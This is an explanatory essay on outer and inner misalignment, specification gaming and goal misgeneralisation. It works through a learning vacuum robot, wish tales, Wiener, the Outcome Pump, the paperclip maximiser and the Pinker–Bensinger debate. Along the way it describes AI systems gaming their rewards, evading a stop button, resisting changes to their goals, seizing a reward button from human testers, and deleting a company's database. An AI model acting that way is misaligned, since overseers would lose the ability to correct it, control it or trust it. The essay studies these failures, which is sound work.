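# The gap between what a designer specifies and what a system pursues, and the analogies used to explain it

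## What was meant, what was specified and what is pursued

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people want. Nobody can put an intention into a machine directly, so a designer writes down a goal or a way of scoring results, or collects judgements from other people, and the finished system may or may not behave as the designer intended. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be quite sure it is the purpose they really have. Researchers have often explained the problem through cases that need no technical knowledge, such as wishes that come true to the letter, bonus schemes that backfire, programs that surprise their authors, and human beings, who use contraception even though natural selection shaped them for reproduction. How much we can learn about AI from these cases depends on exactly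 what goes wrong in them, which is easier to identify with a small example.

### One vacuum robot, two failures

Suppose a manufacturer builds a vacuum robot that learns by trial and error, and gives it one point for every gram of dust it collects. If the flat holds 100 grams of dust, the robot scores 100 by cleaning it once and stopping. It scores 1,000 if it keeps emptying its bag on the carpet and cleaning again until it has collected the same dust ten times. The owner wanted a clean floor, but this higher-scoring behaviour leaves dust on the carpet for most of the day.

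An earlier version of the example appears in a footnote by Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They warn that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Measuring how clean the floor is would be better, but weighing dirt is easier. In a later edition of the same chapter, the agent dumps the dirt it has already collected. The chapter proposes instead awarding a point for each clean square of floor at each moment, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. This discourages the robot from emptying its bag onto the carpet, because dirty squares earn no points. But the measure still leaves out things an owner might care about. A robot that does a mediocre job all day can reach the same average cleanliness, and so the same score, as one that cleans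 energetically and then takes long breaks.

Suppose a different manufacturer seals the bag, so that no gram can count twice, and trains its robot in show flats where a draught happens to leave all the dust under the window. The robot becomes very good at cleaning these flats. A family then buys it for a house where dust gathers by the front door. It drives to the window, passes back and forth over clean boards, and collects nothing. The scoring rule was reasonable this time, but in the show flats "go where the dust is" and "go under the window" earned the same score, and the robot learned to go under windows.

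An ordinary household robot would do neither thing, or at least not for these reasons, because the example needs a machine that learns from a score. Conn (2016) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* that the Roomba's designers know the customer wants a clean floor, while the machine executes a procedure they expect to work.

The *intended goal* is what the designer or user wants, including conditions nobody thought to state, such as not putting the dust back. The *specified objective* is what somebody wrote down, rewarded or asked for, here grams of dust. The *pursued goal* is what the system aims at, as far as its behaviour shows. *Outer misalignment* is a difference between the intended goal and the specified objective, and it explains the emptied bag. *Inner misalignment* is a difference between the specified objective and the goal the trained system pursues, and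 it explains the robot under the window.

The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defined the inner problem more narrowly. The paper reserved it for "mesa-optimisers", networks that themselves search through possible actions for those that do well by an internally represented objective. A network's behaviour alone does not reveal whether it works this way, so the wider, behavioural sense is more practical for comparing machines with kings and employees. However, as the paper observes, any object can be credited with a goal on the basis of its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Describing a system as pursuing a goal is therefore useful only where it helps predict what the system will do in untried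 situations.

### Telling the two gaps apart

A robot's behaviour alone does not show which gap is at fault. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that scatters the dust it has swept back onto the floor so that it can go on sweeping. The scene is almost the same as the textbook's, but they present it as an inner failure. Training rewards a clean floor, while the robot has learned to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Both goals produced the same behaviour until the robot had a chance to make the floor dusty again. The difference shows in the score, which rises when the textbook's agent dumps its dirt and cleans it up again but falls when this robot scatters dust. A manufacturer with the outer problem has to change how it awards points, while one with the inner problem can keep the points as they are and has to change the flats it trains the robot in.

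The inner gap can open because engineers select a network by what it does, and have no direct way to select it by what it aims at. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π for its policy, the rule that turns situations into actions. *O*<sub>base</sub> is the specified objective and *O*<sub>mesa</sub> the objective the network has come to use. The network acts as well as it can by *O*<sub>mesa</sub>, and training picks the parameters whose actions do best by *O*<sub>base</sub>. So *O*<sub>mesa</sub> affects the selection only through the actions it leads to, and any learned objective that produces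 the same actions in the show flats will pass. (The formula assumes that a network acts optimally by its own objective, which real networks do not, but the point survives without that.)

Training data that shows which goal was intended does not necessarily make a network pursue it. In another of their examples, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds and the training rewards light. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button, but training selects networks by their behaviour, so it favours neither.

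Where the line between the gaps falls also depends on what counts as specification. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, include the training environment and the training algorithm along with the reward, which makes the draughty show flats a mistake in the specification. If only the score or the request counts, the flats belong to the inner problem. A system can have both problems at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. For example, a robot that earns points per gram, has an unsealed bag and has only trained under windows might empty its bag under every window in the house.

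In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is specification gaming that exploits a training reward or a test score. The weight of the dust is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what people chose it for once they or their systems are driven to raise it. The failure under the window is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

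### Clumsiness, breakdown and bad actors

A robot can also leave a floor dirty because it is bad at cleaning. If it gets stuck behind the sofa, it has failed at its goal without adopting another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes goal failures from capability failures in this way, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a test for goal failures. In the new setting, the system must still have the abilities the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. A robot that cannot climb over the doorstep does not meet the first condition, so its dirty hallway is not evidence of a wrong goal.

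The distinction matters to engineers because a better map helps a clumsy robot but gets the window robot to the window sooner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if the part of a planning system that evaluates outcomes is biased, improving the part that predicts them can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong end. Kenton and colleagues discuss a related distinction between whether an agent is trying to do what a person wants and whether it is competent at it. They conceded in 2021 that nobody knew how to define "trying" mathematically for an AI system. The behavioural test avoids this problem without solving it.

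A malfunction is a departure from the design, such as a jammed brush or a scale that reads 1,000 grams for a 100-gram load. The robot that empties its bag has no broken part. The distinction is less clear if a faulty scale stays in place during training, because the robot may learn to exploit the fault, which is by then part of the specified objective.

Misuse is different again, because the system may do exactly what its user asks, as when someone tells the robot to vacuum up a flatmate's ring and it obeys. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks partly by who has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms a system causes without knowing it, and structural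 risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations or systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Real cases often mix these categories, they add. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned, instinctive bias, but their misalignment category is still narrower than the outer and inner gaps together, since either gap can occur in a robot that has no notion of what its owner wants.

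### How current systems get their objectives

The points in the vacuum example are a simple reward function, which is code that scores what happened with a number. Reward functions suit games and simulated robots, where a program can measure the result. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, engineers start by training the model to predict the next word in text from the web. This produces a system with broad abilities and no particular task. Developers then use other signals to push it towards behaviour they want.

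One such signal is human ratings, which are used for qualities like helpfulness that nobody can write a formula for. People judge samples of the model's output, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the main model to score well with the reward model. Kenton and colleagues note that the method is attractive because people can use it to train a system for tasks they can evaluate but could not demonstrate. The specified objective is then the approval that the reward model predicts. This can differ from the quality of the answer, because a rater can miss an error and the reward model can predict the rater's judgement incorrectly.

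Developers also train models on tasks that a program can grade. If the task is to write code, the grader runs the code against a set of tests. If it is to solve a mathematics problem, the grader compares the result with a known answer. Any way of passing the check earns the reward.

Finally, developers write standing instructions for the model, and users write requests. Neither changes the parameters of a finished model, and how the model responds depends on its earlier training. A request is also a specified objective, written in ordinary language and missing the conditions that people leave unstated when they talk to each other.

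None of these methods lets a developer write the pursued goal into the network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people in machine learning choose an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm finds the parameters, so nobody programs each one by hand. The window robot's software has no "go under the window" line that a programmer could delete.

### Why researchers use familiar cases

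Researchers give mostly brief reasons for their analogies, and some of those reasons have to be inferred from their arguments. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, told Conn that the robot "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind", and that the trouble is the wrong objective, as with King Midas. His robot needs no hatred to do this, though he does not say there that he means it to replace the film robot that turns on its makers out of hatred. In Conn's own example, a household robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner in a home with no meat cooks the cat, also without ill will.

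A simpler reason to use analogies is to reach lay readers. Krakovna and colleagues say that everyone has encountered specification gaming, even if not by that name, and give the examples of King Midas and a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark.

Analogies also let researchers make claims that do not depend on one design. Kenton and colleagues say that societies and firms are notorious for rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and that AI systems are no exception. If the fault lies in the mismatch between what is rewarded and what is hoped for, it should persist when the technology changes. According to Conn, Russell makes an equally general working assumption that the robot will solve whatever formal problem people define for it. But an argument that leaves out how a system works cannot establish that any given system behaves like an efficient solver of the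 problem it was set.

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to explain their concepts. In a footnote, they call the comparison an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. They also wanted to retire the older term "optimization daemons", partly because it came out of discussions of humans and evolution and had picked up human associations.

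### How to judge an analogy

Philosophers of science call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the less familiar case the target. In an argument from analogy, people reason that because the two are alike in certain known respects and the source has some further feature, the target plausibly has it too. We can't judge such an argument just by counting likenesses. Paul Bartha repeats an example of this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). "Has the same colour as" behaves logically just like "is congruent with", and swans of one colour often gather in groups, but we shouldn't infer that congruent line segments do too.

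Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that an analogy is acceptable only if the known similarities are causally connected with the feature being inferred, and no essential property or causal relation of the source is known to be missing in the target. She also required the similarities to be observable, which would rule out analogies in mathematics. Physicists had used the flow of fluids to develop a theory of heat. On Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. Bartha thinks her conditions are on the right track but too strict, because a strong correlation can sometimes stand in for a known cause, and what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. He requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and reason to think that the same kind of connection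 could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

Evaluating a comparison with AI means naming the source and the target, stating the mechanism they are supposed to share, and looking for disanalogies, which are differences that affect the conclusion. The fact that a robot has wheels and a chatbot doesn't is irrelevant here.

How demanding the test should be depends on the analogy's purpose. Some analogies only illustrate, and for these clarity matters more than closeness. Others suggest a hypothesis. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound gave mice an S-shaped tail, an effect previously known only from morphine. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy was a reason to run the tests, which provided the evidence. An analogy can also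 be evidence itself, as when engineers predict stresses in a structure from water in pipes because the same equations govern both. An existence proof is modest evidence of this kind. One real instance shows that something can happen, but not how often it does or whether it will happen in a different sort of system.

Letting an analogy direct research for long is risky. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched spectral lines for musical harmonics, until quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an unproductive analogy can become entrenched as researchers keep producing data that fit it.

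By this test the vacuum robot is an illustration. It might be used to explain a language model that learns from human ratings, since in both cases training favours whatever raises a score, and the score is only a stand-in for what people want. But the two differ in serious ways. A human rater may notice a trick and mark it down, while the robot's scale cannot recognise dust it has already weighed. The robot learns only from its points, while a language model has trained on a vast amount of text about what people want and mean. The robot is also invented, and its behaviour follows from how somebody set up the example, so it cannot count as evidence about any real system.

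## Tales of wishes granted to the letter

People told stories about obedient helpers long before they built machines that could follow instructions. In the stories AI researchers still use, someone gives a reasonable-sounding order, something powerful carries it out, and the person regrets giving it. The order goes wrong for a different reason in each story, and an engineer would need a different remedy each time, although researchers tend to cite the stories together as if they all illustrated the same problem.

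### Midas, the broom, the paw and the golem

Ovid tells the story of King Midas in his *Metamorphoses*, and the *Midas* page on Theoi, a website of classical texts, gives the passage in translation. Midas looks after Silenus, an old companion of the god Bacchus (Dionysus to the Greeks), and Bacchus offers him any reward he likes. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He is delighted when the gift works on a twig, a stone and an apple. But at dinner, the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. The wish needed an exception, at least for food and drink. In many modern versions, Midas also turns his daughter to gold. She is not in Ovid's passage, but Nathaniel Hawthorne made her a main character in a children's version of the 1850s.

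In Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), a boy waits until his master is out, then uses one of the master's spells to make a broom fetch water. The order is sound and the broom carries it out well, but the boy has forgotten the words that stop it. He splits the broom in two, both halves get up and carry water, and the house floods until the master comes home and sends the brooms back to their corner.

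In Jacobs's 1902 short story *The Monkey's Paw*, an elderly couple, the Whites, acquire a mummified paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. Mr White can't think of anything he lacks, so he takes his son Herbert's suggestion and wishes for £200 to pay off the house. The next day a man from Herbert's employer tells the couple that Herbert has died in the factory machinery. The firm admits no liability but offers the family £200. Mr White gets exactly the money he wanted, but not in a way he wanted. Ten days after the death, his wife makes him wish Herbert alive again, although the machinery left the body almost unrecognisable. When something starts knocking at the front door, he uses the last wish to make it stop.

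A golem is an artificial man of clay in Jewish legend, and the most famous one belongs to Rabbi Loew of sixteenth-century Prague. What goes wrong with it depends on who is telling the story. According to *Golem Revival*, an article from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, the Prague legend first appears in the early nineteenth century, with a golem that only fetches water and chops wood. In a similar version, from a column in Jewish World Review, the golem has the same defect as the broom and carries water until the kitchen floods. The writer I. L. Peretz made it a fighter, in a story that the Jewish Museum Berlin dates to 1890. According to a summary in The Reading Life's blog post *Golem by I. L. Peretz* (2013), the rabbi orders the golem to defend the ghetto against murderous attacks, and it kills so many people that the Jews it is guarding start to worry that there will be no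 gentiles left to work for them on the Sabbath. The golem is still following its order, even though the order no longer serves its purpose. In other versions the golem just goes berserk, which is closer to a malfunction than to obeying a badly worded order. In the Jewish Museum in Prague's *The Golem of Prague*, for example, it turns violent one Sabbath evening and the rabbi stops it by erasing a letter.

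### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, often returned to these stories when writing about computers. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He took draughts programs that learned to beat their own programmers as a sign of originality. Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known of these programs, disputed that conclusion in the same journal.

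Wiener worried most about speed. People can criticise what a machine is doing only once they understand it, and by then the machine may have finished. A means of stopping the machine doesn't help someone who doesn't know it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because they get no sensation of where their limbs are. He remarked that the sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the right spell. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

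Wiener wrote that the apprentice's story is one of many that assume magic to be "literal-minded". After retelling "The Monkey's Paw", he explained that he expected the same trouble outside fairy tales, wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose without fully communicating it. He didn't say what makes two agencies foreign. A natural reading is that people who share a way of life leave most of their conditions unspoken and rely on each other to fill them in, which a machine of 1960 could not do.

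In one example without magic, he considered learning machines that decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which he thought quite likely to exist one day. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win what he called "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its survival. This is the closest of his examples to current practice, because the war game is a training environment and the points are a specified objective.

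Wiener's best-known sentence on the subject follows from these two lines of thought. If we use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that we cannot effectively interfere once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". People often remember this warning but forget that it is conditional. Wiener asked for a perfect statement of purpose only where nobody would have a chance to correct a mistake.

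Wiener (1950) had already told some of these stories in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book that he revised in 1954. He sorted decision-making machines into two types. In the revised text, a machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw. It is completely literal-minded, and we should not let it decide anything until we have examined the rules it follows. A machine that can learn is like a genie in a bottle, and nothing obliges it to make decisions that we would have made or would accept. In current terms, the paw is a case of outer misalignment. The genie looks more like inner misalignment, though Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to have aims of its own. He also thought the paw could be "of skin and bone", since armies and corporations can use people as cogs.

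By 1964, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. He argued that a machine set to play for victory will ignore everything except victory as the rules define it, so a programmer who wants his own side to survive must write survival into the definition. This is consistent with the earlier book if learning improves a machine's methods but doesn't change its goal. The robot that learned to clean under windows shows why that assumption is unsafe. Despite the title, Wiener said little about the golem's excesses. He called the machine the golem's modern counterpart because people made both in imitation of a creator.

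The 1964 book also contains the beginnings of a remedy. Nobody can write a complete set of rules for doing some tasks well, such as translation, so Wiener suggested putting a human expert into the system as a critic, who would teach the machine by exercises much as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. Developers who train language models on human ratings do something similar.

### From magic to thought experiments

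Later writers kept the plot of these tales but replaced the magic with imaginary technology. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, described the Outcome Pump, a device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The device has no mind, so it can't be malicious or obtuse, and it brings everything about through ordinary physical causes. In the story, you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building and your mother is inside. You use a photograph to identify her to the device and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre.

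It helps to write out how the device works. If events lead to an outcome *o*, it resets time with probability *r*(*o*), and this repeats until some run of events survives. If *P*(*o*) is how likely the outcome was without the device, then the chance of ending up with it is

$$P'(o) = \frac{P(o)\,\bigl(1 - r(o)\bigr)}{\sum_{x} P(x)\,\bigl(1 - r(x)\bigr)}$$

Suppose that without the device your mother has a 95% chance of staying in the building, a 4.9% chance of leaving it with a firefighter and a 0.1% chance of leaving it in an explosion. (These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky gives none for the fire.) If you ask only that she be outside, the reset probability *r* is 1 if she stays and 0 otherwise, and she leaves with the firefighter 98 times in 100. If instead *r* falls with her distance from the building, as in the story, it might be 0.999 when the firefighter puts her down across the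 street and 0 when the explosion throws her much farther. She then leaves in the explosion about 95 times in 100. You would describe both requests as asking the device to get her out of the building.

Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. A wish to get someone out of a burning building can specify that she must be alive, but she might then be alive and terribly burned, and there are more ways for things to go wrong than anyone can list. The arithmetic suggests that the danger depends on how strongly a system optimises as well as on what the request leaves out. A device that only rules out the worst case mostly delivers what would have happened anyway, and people who leave burning buildings tend to leave them alive. The unstated conditions start to matter when the device pushes hard towards an extreme, because extreme results usually come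 about in unusual ways.

The device also has a Regret Button to protect the user, and the device strongly favours futures in which nobody presses it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you, so you never press it. Unlike the apprentice, who had no way to stop the broom, you have a stopping mechanism, but it is one more thing that the device can get around.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*. A superintelligent system satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. In his examples, a system told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make us happy instead, it puts electrodes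 in our pleasure centres. Each new wording rules out the previous failure but still allows another. Bostrom allows that such a system might know perfectly well what its makers meant, but the examples assume that it would still act on the goal it has.

The paperclip maximiser is the most famous of these thought experiments, but it did not begin as a story about wording. Bostrom used it in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to show that a very intelligent machine need not have humanlike motives. It could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. Paperclips suited the example because nobody cares about them very much. Later in the paper, he imagines a well-meaning team making a big mistake in designing a goal system, after which the machine turns first the Earth and then parts of space into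 paperclip factories.

People have since disagreed about what kind of mistake the paperclip maximiser illustrates. In *Superintelligence*, somebody gives a machine that runs a factory the goal of maximising paperclip production. This is a modern version of the Midas story, because the machine pursues the goal its owner stated and the owner forgot to limit it. Yudkowsky, who also used the example early on, has said that he had a different failure in mind. In his version, the designers try to give the machine some other goal, but training leaves it with a preference for worthless things that happen to be shaped like paperclips. The online forum LessWrong renamed its entry on the subject "squiggle maximizer" to avoid the association with the factory.

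The 2003 paper does not settle the matter, since a mistake in designing a goal system could be either kind. But the answer affects the remedy. A factory owner with the Midas problem needs a better statement of what he wants. On Yudkowsky's reading, even a perfect statement would make no difference, because the machine never adopted the stated goal. A wish in the old tales always takes effect as spoken, so the tales can illustrate outer misalignment but are almost no help in explaining inner misalignment.

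### Wrong readings and harmful means

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) proposes measuring how far AI agents stray from what their users mean, and the two kinds of genie it describes are useful for sorting these cases. A "Dionysus" genie takes a request literally and returns something the person never intended, as when somebody asks for coffee and gets a coffee plantation. A "golem" genie delivers what the person wanted but does damage in the process. If asked to book a seat on a full flight, it might break into the airline's database and force a reservation. Neither label covers simple errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when the user asked for the third's.

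Midas belongs with Dionysus, and so does Tithonus, whose lover in Greek myth asked for him to live for ever but forgot to ask for him to stay young. The monkey's paw is a golem by this definition, because Mr White got the right sum by terrible means. So is Peretz's golem, which does protect the ghetto. Schneier and Raghavan put the broom with the golem, but it doesn't fit very well. The apprentice asked for water, and carrying water is a harmless way to get it. The harm comes from the amount, which the division doesn't separate from bad readings or bad methods. Schneier and Raghavan call the paperclip maximiser "the ultimate golem genie". That description suits the factory version but doesn't cover the one in which nobody asked for paperclips.

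They also note that one botched task can have both characteristics. The Outcome Pump, for example, accepts a corpse as "out of the building" and blows up the building to get it out. The distinction is still useful in practice. An agent that might misread a request can ask what the user meant before it starts. Asking does little to stop an agent that has understood the request and is about to hack an airline. Withholding the access it would need is better protection, just as keeping a golem in the house protects people in the street even if the rabbi has phrased its orders badly.

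In a second essay, *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan say that Midas could not have set out every restriction on his wish in advance. A reader replied in the comments that he could have asked for gold only when he touched rocks, or only when he shouted a magic word as he touched something. The reader is right about Midas. A short list of what the gift may affect is much easier to write than a complete list of what it must leave alone, and turning rocks to gold would have made him rich enough. This solution works because Midas needs so little from the gift. An agent told to cut a company's costs must be free to affect many things to be useful, so listing what it may affect soon becomes as hard as listing the exceptions.

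### What a made-up case can support

These tales are fiction, so they can't serve as existence proofs. They can still show that a helper may be obedient without being safe, and readers don't have to believe in magic to accept this. Mr White gets the £200 he wished for, but as compensation for his son's death. Anyone who knows that story will find it hard to believe that a machine must be harmless as long as it does what we ask.

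The tales don't show how often a wish granted to the letter ends badly, because Ovid, Goethe and Jacobs chose their endings, and a wish that turns out well makes a dull story. Schneier and Raghavan write that the same warning appears in every culture over thousands of years. That may be evidence about what people fear or enjoy hearing, but retelling an invented event does not make a real one more likely. Some tales also have obliging genies, such as the slave of the lamp, who makes Aladdin rich and serves him well. Wiener mentions him in the 1964 book as the perfect subordinate, who wants no day off and never gives his master a questioning glance. Wiener was troubled that such a servant would not reprove a master with bad intentions either, which is a worry about misuse.

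Some of the magic is also less neutral than the comparison with machines requires. In Jacobs's story, a holy man put the spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. Its first owner used his third wish to ask for death, and the second found his own experiences almost too terrible to talk about. A process indifferent to the Whites could have produced £200 in many ways, most of them dull, and a fatal accident would be a strange one. The plot depends on a spell designed to hurt, though Wiener presents the paw as literal-minded. He also lists the fisherman's genie among the literal-minded agencies of magic, but the genie fits even less well, because he grants no wish and has sworn to kill whoever lets him out. Bacchus, by contrast, sees at once that Midas has chosen badly, is sorry about it, and grants the wish anyway.

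An argument from analogy also needs a connection in the familiar case that could hold in the unfamiliar one, and magic has no mechanism to examine. A wish is granted literally because the storyteller says so. The reason to expect something similar of a machine is that a process searching for the highest score gives no weight to anything the score leaves out. Wiener's war game and Yudkowsky's device both rest on that reasoning, and the Midas story makes it neither stronger nor weaker.

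One reply to all the tales is that people seldom get only one attempt at an instruction. If an assistant brings the wrong coffee, we send it back. Wiener himself wrote in 1964 that we usually get what we want through feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what we expected and turning back before it is too late. Most of the tales allow for correction. Midas admits his mistake, and Bacchus tells him to wash off the gift in the river Pactolus. The apprentice's master comes home in time. A manufacturer whose vacuum robot empties its bag on the carpet can change the scoring rule by the end of the week.

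But revision takes time, and a machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Revision also helps only if the damage can be repaired. The Whites' later wishes do not give them their son back as he was, and Schneier and Raghavan mention an AI agent that deleted a company's database and all the backups in April 2026. Wiener thought the danger was much greater when nobody can inspect the process until it reaches its final goal, and he said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. People also cannot count on revising an objective if leaving it unchanged helps the system achieve it, as with the Regret Button and Bostrom's machine that resists any change to its goal.

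Some harms also don't look like harms until late. Many people in Wiener's day trusted fail-safe devices, which keep a machine from doing harm when it breaks down. He thought these were useful against dangers that somebody had already recognised, but of very little value against any others. Engineers can design a pump to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding, but only because they know that pumps can explode.

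## Whether a capable system would know what was meant

Many people who hear the wish tales object that the helper is too stupid to be dangerous. A neighbour who hears "get my mother out of that building" knows without asking that she should come out alive. They argue that a machine clever enough to arrange an explosion ought to know this too, and that one that doesn't would probably be too confused to threaten anybody.

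### The objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection to Wiener's successors in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. The essay appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection that takes Wiener's popular book as its starting point. Pinker cites scenarios in which a machine that has to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one that has to make us happy puts us all on dopamine drips. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they rest on the unlikely assumptions that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that the machine can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its makers want. He argues that engineers can't forget to install the ability to weigh conflicting goals or interpret a speaker's intentions, because those abilities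 are part of intelligence.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that such a machine would never become powerful. If it was confused enough to take "maximise human pleasure" to mean dopamine drips for everybody, it would be just as confused about other things, such as whether a million amps would fry its own circuits. In another version of his argument, the machine knows that somebody wrote its goal crudely, and sees that the plan it has derived from the goal contradicts everything it knows about the subject. Loosemore thought it ludicrous to call a machine superintelligent if it would carry out the plan anyway.

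The objection that a capable system would know what was meant is strong against any story in which the harm comes from misreading an ordinary word. A machine that can run an economy would not plausibly answer a request for coffee with a coffee plantation, as the genie does.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in 2013 that the genie may know exactly what you meant and not care. His point is easier to see in the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action *a* with the best expected result:

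$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is how well that outcome meets its goal. What people mean by their words is a fact about the world, so learning it improves *P*. A paperclip machine with a good grasp of English will correctly predict that the factory's owner would be horrified to see the Earth turned into paperclips. But this prediction affects its choice only if *U* gives some weight to the owner's wishes, or if a horrified owner might switch the machine off before it has finished.

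The same reasoning answers Loosemore's second version. One of his critics imagined a machine whose code contains a badly written function labelled "programmersSatisfied". The machine might well notice that maximising this function won't satisfy its programmers. But it is more likely to ignore the label than to treat the mismatch as a reason to stop, because only the function determines what the machine does.

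Pinker relies on the same distinction elsewhere in his essay. To explain why clever robots wouldn't want to dominate us, he says that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power. But by the same argument, intelligence doesn't bring a wish to do what the speaker intended, even if it can include the ability to work out what that was.

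Bensinger argues that even if a machine will eventually be able to work out what we mean, we can't simply give it the goal of doing what we mean, because programmers have to build that goal into an early version, before it can understand the phrase. They also have to rely on their own incomplete understanding of meaning and intention. The finished machine might be able to explain exactly where they went wrong, but it would have no reason to correct the mistake unless they had already given it one.

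This reply is weaker than it looks. It shows that understanding doesn't guarantee obedience, but not that a capable machine will disobey. It also assumes that people write a goal into a simple program that later becomes intelligent. But language models understand much of what people mean before developers start training them to be helpful.

The reply also doesn't address Pinker's point about testing. He notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since they peaked in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accidents, and he expects the same approach to make AI safe. People who worry about AI need a separate argument against this. In the discussion that followed Bensinger's reply, one participant described a machine that gets a reward whenever a person presses a button, which the person does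 when the machine behaves morally. As long as the person can outwit it, the machine gets rewards by behaving well, and it has good reason to confirm that it is learning morality. Once it can outwit the person, it can take over the button. This kind of test becomes less informative as the machine gets better at predicting what the testers want to see.

### Ordinary requests and their loopholes

People sometimes understand a request and exploit its wording anyway. Suppose a couple tell their teenage daughter to be home by eleven. She comes in at five to eleven, says goodnight, and goes out again at ten past. She knows what her parents wanted, and she used that knowledge to find a way to follow the rule while defeating its purpose. Explaining the rule again would be enough for a child who had misheard the time, but it would be pointless with her.

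The daughter wanted to be somewhere else. A machine need not have a competing goal, so anyone who compares it with her has to explain where one would come from. It might come from a badly specified objective, from training that left the machine with a goal nobody chose, or from another person's orders.

Requests between people mostly work because listeners fill in what speakers leave out. Linguists call the study of this *pragmatics*. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people treat conversation as a joint effort. They assume a speaker is saying what the conversation's purpose calls for, and they infer things that the words alone don't support. If someone asks for "some" of your crisps, you offer the bag, although one crisp would arguably satisfy the literal request.

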